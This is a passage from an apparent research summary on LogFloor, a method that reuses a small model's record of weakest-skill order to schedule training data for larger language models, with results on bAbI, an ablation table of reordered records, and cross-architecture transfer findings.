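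On five kinds of question from bAbI, a set of artificial question-answering tasks, all eight large-model runs reached every target. They used 39.4% fewer tokens in total than runs with equal shares, or 37.6% fewer when the small runs' tokens are included. This was as good as running LogFloor directly on the large model. The average saving per run was lower, at 30.9% (95% interval 4.6% to 50.9%), because the longest runs count for more in the total.

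To find out whether the order itself was responsible, Choi and colleagues altered one small model's record for five academic subjects: mathematics, science, history, law and social science, and humanities. They used each version in the same eight large-model runs.

| What the large model received | Runs that reached all targets | Rounds saved in total | Average saving per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record in its original order | 8 of 8 | 60.3% | 46.8% |
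| The same overall mixture in every round | 8 of 8 | 10.3% | −2.9% |
| The record in reverse | 8 of 8 | 6.0% | −13.6% |
| The record in random order | 6 of 8 | Not defined | Not defined |
| Only the weakest skill of each round, in order | 8 of 8 | 25.0% | 27.9% |

The original order was faster than the fixed mixture in six of the eight runs, equal in one and slower in one, and the comparison with the reversed record gave the same result. The order clearly helped, though by varying amounts. Choi and colleagues had chosen this small run before training any of the large ones, but they made it their main example because every version of it except the shuffled one reached all the targets. Records from two other small runs also worked in all 16 attempts, but some altered versions of those records failed.

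The advantage of order over mixture was smaller on bAbI. In a separate test on bAbI, the original record saved 35.1% of the tokens and the fixed mixture saved 20.1%, so the mixture kept more than half of the benefit. The method also doesn't always work between architectures. A record from Qwen, a transformer, worked well for Mamba, but results in the other direction were mixed.

Liu and colleagues measured the order in which skills emerged during ordinary training. In these experiments, LogFloor instead recorded which skill was furthest from a chosen target, so the order can change with the targets. The experiments also used models that had finished their general training, and the savings were weak when Choi and colleagues started from very early checkpoints instead.

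Small and large models were nevertheless similar in this setting. At matching points in training, the two weakest of the five skills overlapped by 93% between sizes, compared with 40% expected by chance. The overlap was almost the same whether or not the two runs shared a seed.

The table's row for the reversed record is the most informative about whether the sequence is invariant. All eight large models still reached every target, and in total they needed slightly fewer rounds than with equal shares. Most of them reached the targets much faster with the small model's order, but none of them needed that order to reach them.
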